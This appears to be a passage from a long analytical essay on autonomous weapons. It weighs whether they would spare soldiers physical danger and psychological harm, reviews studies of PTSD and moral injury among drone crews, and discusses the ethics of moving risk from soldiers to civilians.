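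In Ukraine, both armies hunt drone crews. Russia's Rubicon, a drone organisation of about 5,000 people, looks for Ukrainian operators up to 10 km behind the front, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, citing an analysis by the *Financial Times*. Both sides use electronic equipment to locate each other's transmitters or try to intercept the video from each other's drones. One Ukrainian operator said that pilots are harder to replace than drones.

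Ukrainian units also target enemy drone pilots. Večernji list's *Mladić koji se bori za Ukrajinu* reported that Yurii Butusov, who commands a specialised drone platoon, told *The Times* that his unit's main aim was to kill Russian drone pilots, because training new ones is slow and expensive. His platoon may study a position for days, then use some drones to blow away the protective nets and another to fly into the bunker. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian general Andrii Biletskyi said in October 2026 that his corps had used drones without limit on every Rubicon position it found.

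Crews further back are safer, but they can still be hit. Ukraine's military said that on 28 November 2026 it had hit a Rubicon base in Berdiansk, 107 km behind the front, and that the attack may have killed more than 30 people and injured up to 70. The Kyiv Independent could not verify this (*'Over 30 killed'*). Earlier that month Ukraine claimed to have struck four Russian drone control posts in one day, one of them inside Russia, but it was still assessing the losses (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*).

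These accounts are good evidence that drone crews are priority targets, but they do not reliably show how many die, because most come from the army that carried out the attack. Neither army appears to publish casualty rates for its drone crews, so outsiders cannot calculate how many lives autonomy would save.

How many soldiers autonomy protects depends on whether drone crews can already work far from the front. Suppose an army has 100 crews of four near the front, and each person has a 1% chance of being killed in a month. The army can expect four deaths a month. If long-range data links let three members of each crew work in the rear, where the risk is a tenth as high, it can expect 1.3. If autonomous drones make those three people unnecessary, it can expect one. Moving them to the rear therefore saves 2.7 lives a month, and autonomy only another 0.3. But if no link reaches the rear and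 all four have to stay near the front, autonomy saves three.

An army that depends on someone else's satellites can lose access to them, so it has a reason to want drones that work without them. The Kyiv Independent reports that unexplained restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service, are threatening Ukraine's strikes on targets 35 to 300 km behind the front. As with jamming, though, losing the link matters mainly for moving targets.

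The gain also depends on what the army does with the pilots it no longer needs. A former Ukrainian drone pilot told the same newspaper, in *'You try not to look at the face'*, that the work was physically and psychologically easier than infantry service. If an army short of infantry replaced its pilots with software and sent the pilots to the trenches, they might be less safe, although they would relieve other soldiers there.

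Autonomous weapons can also kill soldiers on their own side, as the Patriot accidents showed. An army could use drones in "Terminator mode" only where it was sure that none of its own soldiers were nearby, but small groups of soldiers from both sides often get mixed up along the Ukrainian front.

### Robots in the most dangerous jobs

The argument is stronger for infantry, who face far more danger than a Reaper crew. In *Autonomous weapons*, Haiden and Richter (2025) argue that the debate has neglected soldiers' rights and interests. Autonomous weapons could keep soldiers out of danger and spare drone operators work that may traumatise them for life. Haiden and Richter give particular weight to conscription, since many soldiers are drafted against their will. They accept that the weapons are potentially dangerous, but say the usual criticisms apply equally to human soldiers and the weapons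 they control. They conclude that researchers should try to reduce the drawbacks and that there is a strong case against a ban.

A state has a greater duty not to waste a conscript's life than a volunteer's, because it forced the conscript to face danger, while the volunteer has arguably accepted some of it. This is a good reason to replace conscripts with machines where possible, but a person can control many of those machines.

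The comparison with human soldiers is less convincing. Soldiers do kill civilians by mistake and commit crimes, but it matters how often this happens and how far one error spreads. Faulty software repeats its mistake in every drone that runs it, whereas a frightened soldier's misreading of one man's movements is a single error.

Mike LeBlanc, president of the American robot maker Foundation, told the *Financial Times* that the highest purpose of its humanoid robots could be to spare someone from "having to kick in a door" when a gunman may be waiting behind it. In November 2026, Common Dreams relayed the interview and a report that the company was discussing supplying the Israeli military with up to 1,000 robots for Gaza's tunnels, possibly including combat. Casla Institute's *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier* is critical of such robots but concedes that the case for them is not irrational,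 because they don't suffer exhaustion or terror and can enter spaces too dangerous for people.

LeBlanc sells robots, but his example is fair. The first person through a door takes a terrible risk, and an unarmed robot could go instead. It could open the door and send back pictures, and a soldier outside could then decide what to do. Tunnels are harder because rock and concrete block radio signals. A cable might solve that for some distance. Beyond the cable's reach, the army would have to choose between a robot that only explores and one that is also allowed to shoot people it meets, who could be hostages or a family hiding from the bombing.

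Most of the robots that already replace soldiers are remotely controlled. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American bomb-disposal teams steered robots up to roadside bombs. This almost certainly saved lives, because explosions destroyed robots where technicians might have stood. In Ukraine, robots carry supplies to the front. Aktuálně.cz reports that Rubicon attacks them, but no driver dies when it destroys one. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots. These examples don't establish how many soldiers robots have saved. Estimating that would require comparing robot missions with similar missions on foot, and an army might not have attempted some of the robot missions without robots.

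### Does the danger go to civilians?

A weapon that protects soldiers may endanger someone else. The British sociologist Martin Shaw called this risk transfer in *The New Western Way of War* (2005). In his account, Western governments learned from the Vietnam War that deaths among their own soldiers reduced public support. They therefore relied on air power, and on local allies for much of the ground fighting, which moved the danger to those allies and to civilians. Shaw accuses these governments of choosing methods that they know will kill some civilians, not of wanting those deaths.

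NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo and Serbia is a common example. Pilots stayed above 15,000 feet for much of it, out of range of many air defences. Enemy fire killed none of them, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. In April pilots bombed a convoy of refugees near Gjakova that they had mistaken for military vehicles. It is hard to say how many civilians would have lived if the aircraft had flown lower, because a pilot near the ground sees more detail but has only seconds to look and may be under fire.

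Drones avoid that trade-off, because a crew in no danger can watch a house for hours. Van der Linden still argues that remote killing tends to put the protection of troops above the safety of civilians, but the extent can vary. In the American drone campaign in Pakistan, civilians made up about 22% of the people killed in 2009, 7% in 2012 and possibly none in 2013, according to figures he cites from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The crews were equally safe throughout, so their safety cannot explain the change.

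Van der Linden infers that the Americans took too little care at first. That is plausible, though they also carried out fewer strikes in later years and may have chosen different targets. The counts are also uncertain, and the civilian share in 2009 was between 14% and 45%, depending on which estimates one compares.

### Kasher and Yadlin against Margalit and Walzer

Suppose an army can protect its soldiers only by endangering civilians on the other side. The best-known dispute about whether it should do so began in Israel in 2005, when the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin proposed an order of priority for a state fighting terrorism. They argued that the state should first protect its own civilians, then outsiders under its effective control who take no part in terrorism. Its own soldiers come next, ahead of uninvolved outsiders it does not control.

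Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that a state needs a compelling reason to risk a citizen's life. They also argue that terrorists who fight from among their neighbours, in territory the state doesn't control, are responsible for putting those neighbours in danger. Kasher and Yadlin still prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians and require proportionality.

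Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer rejected ranking a state's own soldiers above enemy civilians in 2009, after a war in Gaza. They argue that soldiers are open to attack because they carry weapons and threaten others, and that civilians keep their protection whichever side they live on. If each state could put its own soldiers ahead of the enemy's civilians, they say, the distinction between soldiers and civilians that limits war would weaken everywhere. They ask readers to imagine that Hezbollah has captured an Israeli kibbutz near the Lebanese border. They say the army must take the same care whether the people trapped there are Israelis, foreign volunteers or Lebanese villagers, though they do not ask soldiers to accept unlimited risk.

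Kasher and Yadlin are right that a state has special duties to its citizens. A conscript's parents can reasonably expect their government to care more about him than a foreign government would. The state should therefore give him better armour, training and medical care, but its duty to him is a weaker reason to move the danger to a villager who didn't choose to be there either and isn't armed.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, side with Margalit and Walzer but still defend autonomous weapons. They argue that an army may use such weapons only if civilians on the enemy side then face a lower risk of wrongful death than they would from an all-human army, and only if that risk is as low as technology can make it.

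Simpson and Müller have to answer an objection about fairness, since the army's soldiers escape the risk entirely while civilians keep some of it. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off if fewer of them are likely to drown. In another example, a policy removes a risk for ten million people and reduces it to one in a million for ten million others. The second group does less well but still gains. Simpson and Müller think people could object if an equally good policy divided the risk evenly, but in war no such policy is available.

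This is a sensible test, but an all-human army is the wrong comparison when remote control is possible. Suppose an army has to clear a village. Infantry would lose five soldiers and kill ten civilians. Remotely controlled robots would lose no soldiers and kill six civilians, while autonomous robots would lose no soldiers and kill eight. The autonomous robots pass the first part of the test, because eight is fewer than ten, but they would kill two more civilians than the remotely controlled robots without protecting any more soldiers. The principle of unnecessary risk therefore gives the army no reason to choose autonomy here.

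If jamming rules out remote control, the army has to choose between infantry and autonomous robots, and the robots are better for both soldiers and civilians. A state fighting for a just cause would then have a strong reason to use them, and on Strawser's principle a duty, unless some other objection overrides it. If the robots would instead kill twelve civilians, using them would save five soldiers but kill two more civilians than sending infantry would. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking might allow this if the state did not control the village, but Simpson and Müller would forbid it. Margalit and Walzer would ask whether the army would send the robots if the villagers were its own citizens.

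The number of attacks matters as well. An army that halves the civilian deaths in each attack but attacks three times as often kills 50% more civilians overall. Safer operations may tempt a government to attack more often, so *r*₂ has to cover the whole campaign.

### A machine can afford to wait

Supporters reply that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to both soldiers and civilians. A soldier who sees a man holding something long and dark may fire because he could be killed if he waits. If a $20,000 robot were in his place and waiting three seconds carried a 10% chance of losing it, the expected cost would be $2,000, so an army could have the robot wait for clearer evidence. Riesen argues that this would let armies demand greater confidence that a person is a combatant before attacking, and accept fewer civilian deaths. He cites the engineer John Canning, who wanted machines to target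 weapons and spare the people holding them. Under that approach, a farmer who keeps a rifle for protection might lose the rifle but survive.

The same reasoning weakens the case for putting soldiers ahead of civilians. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking matters when a soldier's life is at stake, but once a machine has taken the soldier's place, the army would mostly be weighing the civilian's life against money. *Virtues and Rules in War* similarly argues that remote pilots may not be allowed to do what a soldier in the middle of a battle may. In *Great Power, Responsibility, and Killing in War*, Underwood (2025), a philosopher and retired US Army colonel, thinks armies with precise, machine-aided weapons should accept more risk to protect others, for example by giving enemies a chance to choose before attacking them.

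But a remotely controlled robot can wait just as long before firing, because its operator isn't in the room either. Autonomy has an advantage only if the link fails or the operator is too slow. Waiting can also endanger other people. If a gunman is aiming at a patrol, a robot that holds fire to avoid killing a possible civilian may let a soldier die.

Commanders may not want robots that hold fire until a target is certain. Waiting will lose some targets, and an officer under pressure to destroy them can lower the level of certainty the robot needs before firing. Many of the drones in Ukraine also destroy themselves when they attack, so the army has already accepted losing them. But a drone's battery may last only half an hour, and the drone is wasted if the battery runs out before it finds a certain target. Designers could have it land or return, or have it attack the most likely target before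 the power runs out.

It is still unclear whether *r*₂ would be lower. Simpson and Müller cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects that it would, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who expects the opposite. Better evidence would come from comparing infantry, remotely controlled weapons and autonomous weapons on the same tasks. An army could build a mock village with fighters, armed civilians and people trying to surrender, and count the wrongful shots. It would also need to record how long each weapon waited before firing, how often waiting prevented a mistake, and how many simulated soldiers died because of the delay.

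Such a trial would have to be large. If one weapon wrongly attacked 2% of the people it encountered and another 1%, testers would need about 2,300 encounters with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Using results from real wars would also require independent investigators to count the dead and armies to disclose the confidence threshold at which their software fired.

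## How much psychological harm do drone crews suffer, and from what?

A Reaper crew in Nevada is already safe from enemy fire, so Riesen's case for replacing it with software depends largely on the psychological harm of killing. Studies of American drone crews have found PTSD or its symptoms in under 1% to about 6% of them, depending partly on whether the researchers read medical records or questioned the crews anonymously. It is much less clear how much of this comes from killing, because crews also work night shifts and long weeks, and watch violence they had no part in.

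A Reaper usually has a crew of three. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, the sensor operator runs the camera and guides the missile, and an intelligence coordinator passes information between them and other units. Some studies cover only the pilots, which affects the results.

### What medical records show

In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used US Air Force records from 2003 to 2011 to compare the mental health of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They looked at 12 outcomes, including PTSD, depression and anxiety. The drone pilots had a 60% higher rate of these problems, but Time magazine reported that the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier mental-health problems. Both groups had lower unadjusted rates than the Air Force as a whole, according to Psychiatric News (2013).

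This is weak evidence that the two jobs are equally stressful. Fewer than 1% of the 709 drone pilots had a PTSD diagnosis. That is seven people at most, too few for a reliable comparison. The study also left out sensor operators.

Later Air Force records, running to June 2019, cover 2,687 drone pilots and 6,793 other crew members. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and number of deployments, the pilots' rate of new mental-health and behavioural problems was 56% below that of airmen in other jobs. The other crew members had about the same overall rate as those airmen, but their PTSD rate was 32% higher.

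Pilots have a strong reason to keep quiet about symptoms, because a mental-health diagnosis grounds an Air Force pilot until treatment has worked. Even with a waiver, a pilot often cannot fly for three months to a year. The Air Force also screens pilots more strictly than other recruits, so some of the difference probably existed before the pilots flew drones.

Army operators work closer to the troops they support and may know the soldiers they see hit. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who worked as drone operators at some point. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.3% of the operators and 6.9% of the others. After adjustment for factors such as age, aptitude scores and time since deployment, the operators' rate of new diagnoses was 34% lower.

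Nelson and colleagues find this reassuring. But the operators were also 35% less likely to take a PTSD screening test, so doctors may have missed some cases. The operators who took the test scored about the same as other soldiers, but there were only 178 of them. The comparison group includes soldiers who had been under fire, so operators could be better off than the infantry and still suffer from their work. The study doesn't separate operators of the Gray Eagle, which carries missiles, from those who only watched and reported.

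### What anonymous surveys show

The most widely quoted figure is 4.3%, from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* by Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014). They asked 1,084 crew members in an online survey to rate 17 symptoms over the past month from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Forty-seven reported the symptoms that the diagnostic manual then required for post-traumatic stress disorder: at least one intrusive symptom, three of avoidance and two of heightened alertness, each at least moderately severe.

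Fewer people, only 17 or 1.6%, scored at or above 50 points, the usual cut-off for a high risk of PTSD. In an earlier survey of 670 crew members, the same research group had found that 5% did. The Air Force had since placed psychologists with security clearances in drone units, which may have helped, but the two surveys also used different methods.

Only 49% of the crews responded. If none of the rest had these symptoms, the true share was about 2.1%, and if they had them twice as often as the respondents, it was about 6.5%. The survey is least informative about crews in the special operations command, where only 27% took part. It also had no question about which traumatic events people had experienced. A quarter of the participants had deployed to combat before joining a drone unit, so those deployments may have caused some of their symptoms.

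*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, by Chappelle and three colleagues (2019), covered 715 crew members who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. According to Nelson and colleagues, 6.2% met the symptom criteria. Because the sample included only people who had witnessed such an event, a higher figure is unsurprising.

The much smaller British study, *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (Phillips and colleagues, 2019), surveyed 40 operators and found no probable cases of PTSD, though 30% had milder symptoms likely to affect their work. Finding no cases is compatible with the American survey's rate of 4.3%, because if that were the true rate, a sample of 40 would contain no cases about one time in six.

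Phillips and colleagues also found that 41% of the operators reported potentially hazardous drinking, and 70% said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. Operators were at no greater risk of mental-health problems than other British military groups. But comparable studies had not asked about impaired functioning, so it is hard to tell whether 70% is unusual.

### Why surveys find more than records

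Medical records include only people who sought help and received a diagnosis, while a survey counts anyone who reports enough symptoms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 crew members (4%) have PTSD, but only 10 of them see a doctor and are diagnosed. The records will show a rate of 1%, well below the true rate. If an anonymous questionnaire detects 32 of the 40 but also wrongly flags 19 of the 960 people without PTSD, it will show 51 cases, or 5.1%, slightly above the true rate.

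Surveys can also understate the problem. Some crew members may not trust a promise of anonymity from their own service, and people with severe symptoms may avoid a questionnaire about them. A structured interview with a clinician would measure the harm better than either method, but Chappelle and colleagues did not use one in 2014.

### Compared with whom?

Chappelle and colleagues point out that the crews' 4.3% is lower than the 10–18% found among troops returning from deployment, and lower than Americans' 8.7% lifetime risk of PTSD. The lifetime comparison is misleading because the crews were reporting symptoms from a single month. About 3.5% of American adults have PTSD in any given year, so the crews look much like the general public, which is a poor result for people the military selected partly for their health.

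For an air force choosing between drones and crewed jets, the relevant comparison is between drone pilots and the pilots of those jets. In the Air Force records to 2019, drone pilots had a rate of problems 56% below that of airmen in other jobs, while the rate for pilots who had deployed in crewed aircraft was 69% below. The drone pilots' rate was therefore about 40% higher than that of the deployed pilots.

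A 2023 review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, states that drone crews show more psychiatric symptoms in general than crews of crewed aircraft. It also cites newer work in which drone pilots had a lower risk of PTSD, and concludes that the direction and severity of the risks remain unclear. The reviewers interpreted the studies without combining their numbers, so the review gives no overall rate. The statement about psychiatric symptoms is more confident and has been repeated more widely, including by Air Force Times in a report on a new study that Congress had ordered.

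To isolate the effect of killing, researchers would need to compare crews who fire with crews who work the same shifts and watch the same events but never fire. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, reports more burnout and moral distress among strike crews than among surveillance crews. It cites the study by Nelson and colleagues, but that study did not measure burnout or compare the two kinds of crew.

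### Killing, watching and being unable to help

A Reaper crew may follow one man for weeks, watching him eat with his family and play with his children, before receiving the order to kill him. The crew then keeps watching to assess the damage. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone operator, described watching on an infrared camera as a dying man's body slowly turned the same colour as the ground. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some crews also have to watch the funeral.

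Norrholm and colleagues describe a sensor operator they call Tom, who guided a missile into the home of a man he had watched for several weeks. The man ran out of the ruins, wounded, carrying a small child who was not moving. Tom later had nightmares, felt intense guilt and avoided children's birthday parties, and a clinical interview confirmed PTSD. His case can't show which experience made him ill: helping to kill, watching the family for a long time, or seeing what the missile did to a child.

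Another patient, Jane, investigated drone accidents for the Air Force and never took part in a strike. She repeatedly watched recordings of collisions and unintended casualties. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later had nightmares in which she was present at the events. An interview confirmed that she too had PTSD, so watching recordings was evidently enough to make at least one person ill.

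Crews can also suffer from being unable to act. Bryant recalled that he could not warn a convoy about a suspected roadside bomb, according to Military.com's *The War You Never Leave*. Troops under fire may call for help from a drone crew that has no missiles left or no permission to fire. Norrholm and colleagues say that some pilots feel survivor's guilt after such failures, and that their own safety and sense of having been in control may make it worse.

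Crew members react to killing differently, and some feel satisfaction or pride, especially after protecting troops on the ground. Norrholm and colleagues also cite Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer who wrote a book on remote killing and found that crews find it easier to kill someone they have seen planting bombs than someone they have mostly seen with his children. If he is right, the effect of killing differs greatly between strikes, and an average would not show this.

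The division of work within drone units offers one way to separate these causes:

| Job | Part in the killing | Watches people being hurt | Works around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on strike missions | Fires the missile | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor operator on strike missions | Guides the missile | Yes | Yes |
| Crew on surveillance missions | None directly | Often | Yes |
| Imagery analyst | May help identify the target | Often | Yes |

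In a 2022 study described by Norrholm and colleagues, Bufford and colleagues divided a large sample of drone personnel into a distressed group and a healthy group. Imagery analysts and strike pilots were more common in the distressed group, while sensor operators were more common in the healthy group. The analysts' distress suggests that people can suffer without firing weapons. The strike pilots' distress fits the idea that killing adds to the harm, but the finding for sensor operators doesn't, unless many of them worked only on surveillance.

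Norrholm and colleagues report that in Phelps's survey of 254 airmen, people who fired weapons had the most psychological trauma. The figures are 73% for those who fired, 11% for those who assisted and 11% for those who watched. These add up to 95%, so they look like shares of all respondents, not the proportion affected in each job. They therefore don't measure how likely a pilot who fires is to be harmed.

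### Civilian deaths and the 2026 Air Force model

The evidence on civilian deaths is stronger. In the 2019 survey of 715 crew members, those who had witnessed bystanders' deaths or felt they shared responsibility for them were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD.

Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory reached a similar result for moral injury, the distress that follows a violation of one's own moral beliefs. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues studied about 370 serving drone personnel for *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, an August 2026 conference presentation. They asked how often each person had experienced 16 kinds of "vicarious" (remotely experienced) combat event, involving enemy forces, friendly forces, non-combatants, weapons, violent acts or a feeling of responsibility. A second questionnaire measured three forms of moral injury: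 from what people had witnessed, from what they had done themselves, and from betrayal.

Exposure to these events was linked to moral injury about twice as strongly as support from colleagues and leaders was. Events that involved non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility mattered most, especially for the form of moral injury that comes from witnessing. Support from leaders mattered mainly for feelings of betrayal.

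The results suggest that the harm depends more on what happened to civilians, and whether the person felt responsible for it, than on firing a weapon. If firing were the main cause, weapon use would probably stand out and crews would be troubled mostly by their own acts. But people may feel responsible because they fired, so the model doesn't rule out killing as a cause.

The two questionnaires also overlap, because someone who has seen civilians die will agree with a statement about having witnessed something morally wrong, even if the experience caused little lasting distress. Colon Rivera and colleagues note that the people with the most harmful experiences may be more likely to leave, and a survey of serving personnel would miss them. The presentation also gives no figure for how many of the 370 have a moral injury, so it is evidence about what causes moral injury but not about how common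 it is.

### Shifts, staffing and the drive home

Working conditions are also linked to PTSD symptoms. In Chappelle and colleagues' 2014 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to have the symptom pattern as those who worked less, and people with more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely as newer arrivals. After the researchers adjusted for age, rank, shift schedule and other factors, these ratios fell to about 1.7 and 1.8, and either could have arisen by chance.

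The effects of long hours are also hard to separate from the effects of seeing violence. Chappelle and colleagues estimated that a full-time crew member spent 30 to 50 hours a week watching live operations, so someone who works an extra ten hours gets less rest and probably sees more deaths. Because the survey didn't record traumatic events, the researchers couldn't compare tired people who had seen many with tired people who had seen few.

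Disturbed sleep is probably the clearest effect of the schedule. About 32% of the crew members who did not meet the PTSD criteria had at least moderate trouble sleeping, and many crews changed shifts every 30 or 60 days. British operators most often named the timing of their work and their shift patterns as sources of stress. In the Air Force records to 2019, drone pilots had a 32% higher rate of sleep disorders than airmen in other jobs. Pilots of crewed aircraft also had a 20% higher rate, so drone work can't explain the whole difference.

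Understaffing makes crews work longer hours. The Air Force went from five daily drone patrols in 2004 to 65 in 2014, and crews complained most about having too little time away from work. None of these studies separates the effect of understaffing from that of the long shifts it causes.

American crews often kill or watch others being killed and then drive home to their families. Former operators find this disorienting. Norrholm and colleagues call the sudden changes "psychological whiplash" and say its long-term effects are poorly understood. Testing whether the drive home does harm would require comparing these crews with others who do the same work while living on a base abroad, though isolation from family might cause problems of its own.

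The data therefore support distinguishing civilian deaths from other combat exposure, and suggest that working conditions contribute to distress. Researchers can't yet separate the effects of firing a missile from those of watching it hit, or the effects of long hours from those of the violence seen during them. These distinctions matter for autonomy because software that chose the target would end the crew's part in that choice, but wouldn't by itself change the shift schedule or stop analysts from watching the results.

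### Israeli and Ukrainian operators

Most of this evidence comes from American crews who were in no physical danger. Israel has used armed drones intensively since October 2023, but there is little research on how its operators have fared. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) studied 41 Israeli operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that suggest a disorder. A few operators could still have been seriously ill, and the study predates the war in Gaza by seven years.

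*Mental Health Challenges Among RPA Operators* (Wagner, 2025) describes an Israeli Air Force plan for a wartime study. The study would compare medical referrals before and during the war, compare drone operators with pilots and special forces, and measure moral injury, which Wagner says researchers had not yet studied in Israeli operators. The abstract gives expected results but no findings.

There appears to be no published study of PTSD or moral injury among Ukrainian drone pilots. Xue and colleagues cite a rate of 21.5% for complex PTSD, a more extensive form of the disorder, but this is for Ukrainian personnel exposed to combat in general. Their figures also need checking. They give the PTSD rate among Nelson's American operators as 8.2%, when the paper itself has 3.3%. (In Otto and Webber's study, 8.2% was the share of drone pilots with any of the 12 mental-health outcomes, which may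 be where the number came from.)

The American rates are a poor guide to the harm among Ukrainian crews. Enemy drones may attack a Ukrainian pilot near the front, and the pilot's friends may die nearby, so fear could cause much of the harm. A Reaper crew watches a target for weeks, while a Ukrainian pilot may watch for only minutes but carry out many more attacks. The former pilot who found flying drones psychologically easier than infantry service was comparing it with one of the most dangerous jobs in the war.

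### The study Congress ordered

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to study how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among people who fly combat drones, analyse combat imagery or assess targets. Air Force Times reports that the study must compare these personnel with crews who fly conventional combat missions and with troops who deploy in non-combat flying roles. The results are due to the armed services committees by December 2026.

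This design would fix several weaknesses of the earlier research. It includes analysts, who see violence without firing, and measures moral injury alongside PTSD. It also has to examine shift work, lost sleep, isolation, witnessing killing remotely, and exposure to civilian casualties. Air Force Times does not list personal responsibility for a strike among these stressors. Unless the Pentagon records who fired and who only watched, the study could produce much more accurate rates of harm and still leave the effect of killing unclear.

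### How many people does deciding to kill harm?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much psychological harm drone crews suffer. Roughly 4–6% of the American crew members in Chappelle's two later surveys met the symptom criteria for PTSD, and some of them probably developed symptoms because of earlier deployments, long hours or events they only watched. PTSD caused by deciding to kill is therefore probably less common than 4–6% among serving American crews, unless people with symptoms were much less likely to respond. The surveys provide little evidence about veterans, whose symptoms may have appeared or worsened after they left the military.

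Moral injury may well be more common than PTSD, since someone can feel lasting guilt without having the other symptoms of PTSD. Estimates of moral injury among soldiers in general range from 5% to 25%, but there is no good estimate for drone crews.

In a typical Reaper strike, analysts or troops on the ground identify the target, a senior officer authorises the attack, the pilot fires and the sensor operator guides the missile. Sharing the work may reduce each person's guilt, or it may leave several people feeling responsible for the same death. The main studies survey the crews but not the officers who authorise their strikes, so they leave out some of the people who most clearly decide to kill.

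A better study would follow crew members from before their first strike until several years after they leave the service, and record what each did and saw. It would compare those who fired with colleagues who watched the same strikes and worked the same hours. If 6% of those who fired and 3% of those who watched developed PTSD, researchers would need about 750 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about 1,500 people in total, some 400 more than answered the 2014 survey.

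## Would letting the machine decide reduce that harm?

Erich Riesen, who widened Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk to cover more than physical danger, thinks it would. Riesen (2022), in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that drones keep soldiers alive, while autonomous weapons would also protect them from the psychological and moral consequences of killing. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

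1. Killing exposes soldiers to psychological risk and to moral risk.
2. A state should not expose its own soldiers to either risk unnecessarily, just as it should not expose them to unnecessary danger of death.
3. Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people who make life-and-death decisions, and no other feasible measure would lower these risks as far.
4. The weapons obey the laws of war as reliably, on average, as weapons with a human in the loop.
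5. Therefore a state fighting a just war has a strong moral reason to use them, and a reason to develop them now.

Riesen accepts that other objections could outweigh this reason.

He gives little support for the claim that nothing else would work as well. His summary for the Blog of the APA does not compare autonomous weapons with shorter shifts, larger crews or better treatment. He also told a reader there that drone pilots can get PTSD at rates as high as troops on the ground. Surveys of drone crews suggest lower rates, but his argument doesn't depend on the rates being equal, because a state should prevent even a few injuries if it can do so without giving up much.

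### Feeling guilty and being guilty

Psychological risk is the chance that killing will make a soldier ill or miserable. Moral risk is the chance that the soldier will deserve blame, whatever he feels about it. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone over a crowded market without checking the area, and it kills a family. If he never learns of the deaths, he may feel no distress, but he is still to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described the opposite case, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child who runs into the road. The driver may never get over it, even though he did nothing wrong.

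If an army stopped showing officers the results of their strikes, it would probably reduce their distress, but the officers would be just as blameworthy and would find it harder to learn from their mistakes.

Riesen's case for lowering moral risk depends on sharing blame. He thinks blame is like pain: it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units than for 100 people to suffer one unit each. For example, if the badness of blame rises with the square of its amount, one pilot with ten units of blame has a badness of 100, while ten engineers with one unit each have a combined badness of only ten.

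This works only if sharing blame leaves each person with less of it, and often it doesn't. If ten engineers all knew that the software had failed a test and any of them could have stopped its release, each may be as blameworthy as a pilot acting alone. Their combined badness would then be 1,000, ten times the pilot's. Riesen also suspects that sharing responsibility protects people from PTSD, but he calls this a hunch.

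He says the law would have to change for blame to move up to companies as he expects, because, as he understands it, American defence contractors are currently shielded from liability. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives a reason to doubt that blame will move upward by itself. Its author, who has taught military ethics to future officers, saw that the computer simulations consultants use to test tactics and, indirectly, to influence what the armed forces buy contained no civilians. The consultants bear almost no responsibility for this omission, while a new lieutenant using the resulting equipment can expect to answer for any civilians he kills. This is one anecdote, but autonomous weapons could make the problem worse, since designers would settle more of the decision in advance.

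### Would soldiers lose moral skill?

Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, in *A Taste of Armageddon*, examine the same proposal from the standpoint of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character that a just society must try to prevent. They ask two questions:

- Can autonomous weapons reduce the risk of moral injury, and do they work better than similar solutions?
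- Even if they can, is this an ethically desirable way to prevent it?

They accept that autonomous weapons could in principle relieve soldiers of killing and so lower their risk of moral injury, but they do not claim in the abstract that the weapons would work better than the alternatives. They also warn of "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue, because soldiers who escape moral injury may instead suffer moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. The abstract is much too doubtful to support some readers' interpretation that replacing soldiers with machines is ethically imperative.

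The philosopher Vallor (2013) had already raised the worry about deskilling in *The Future of Military Virtue*. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that soldiers acquire many military virtues by repetition on the job, so these virtues will slowly fade if machines take over the work. For example, an officer who has reviewed hundreds of strikes may know that a man carrying something long at dawn is usually a farmer. If software makes that judgement for ten years, the unit may have nobody left with this experience. But people will still have to decide how certain the software must be before attacking, and take over when it fails.

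Distance alone doesn't seem to cause this loss. Rebera and Wood (2025) point to the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that virtues still matter in remote warfare. But those pilots still choose whom to attack, and an autonomous weapon would take that choice away.

Deskilling is plausible, but there are two good replies to this worry. Most soldiers never decide to kill anyone, and armies already use exercises to teach skills that people rarely need. Christian Brose, a former adviser to the US Senate, also argues that machines could take over technical work and leave people more time for ethical decisions. An army might instead use that time to launch more drones. The extent of deskilling is unknown, so it is hard to weigh against the injuries that autonomy might prevent.

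### How people could still be injured

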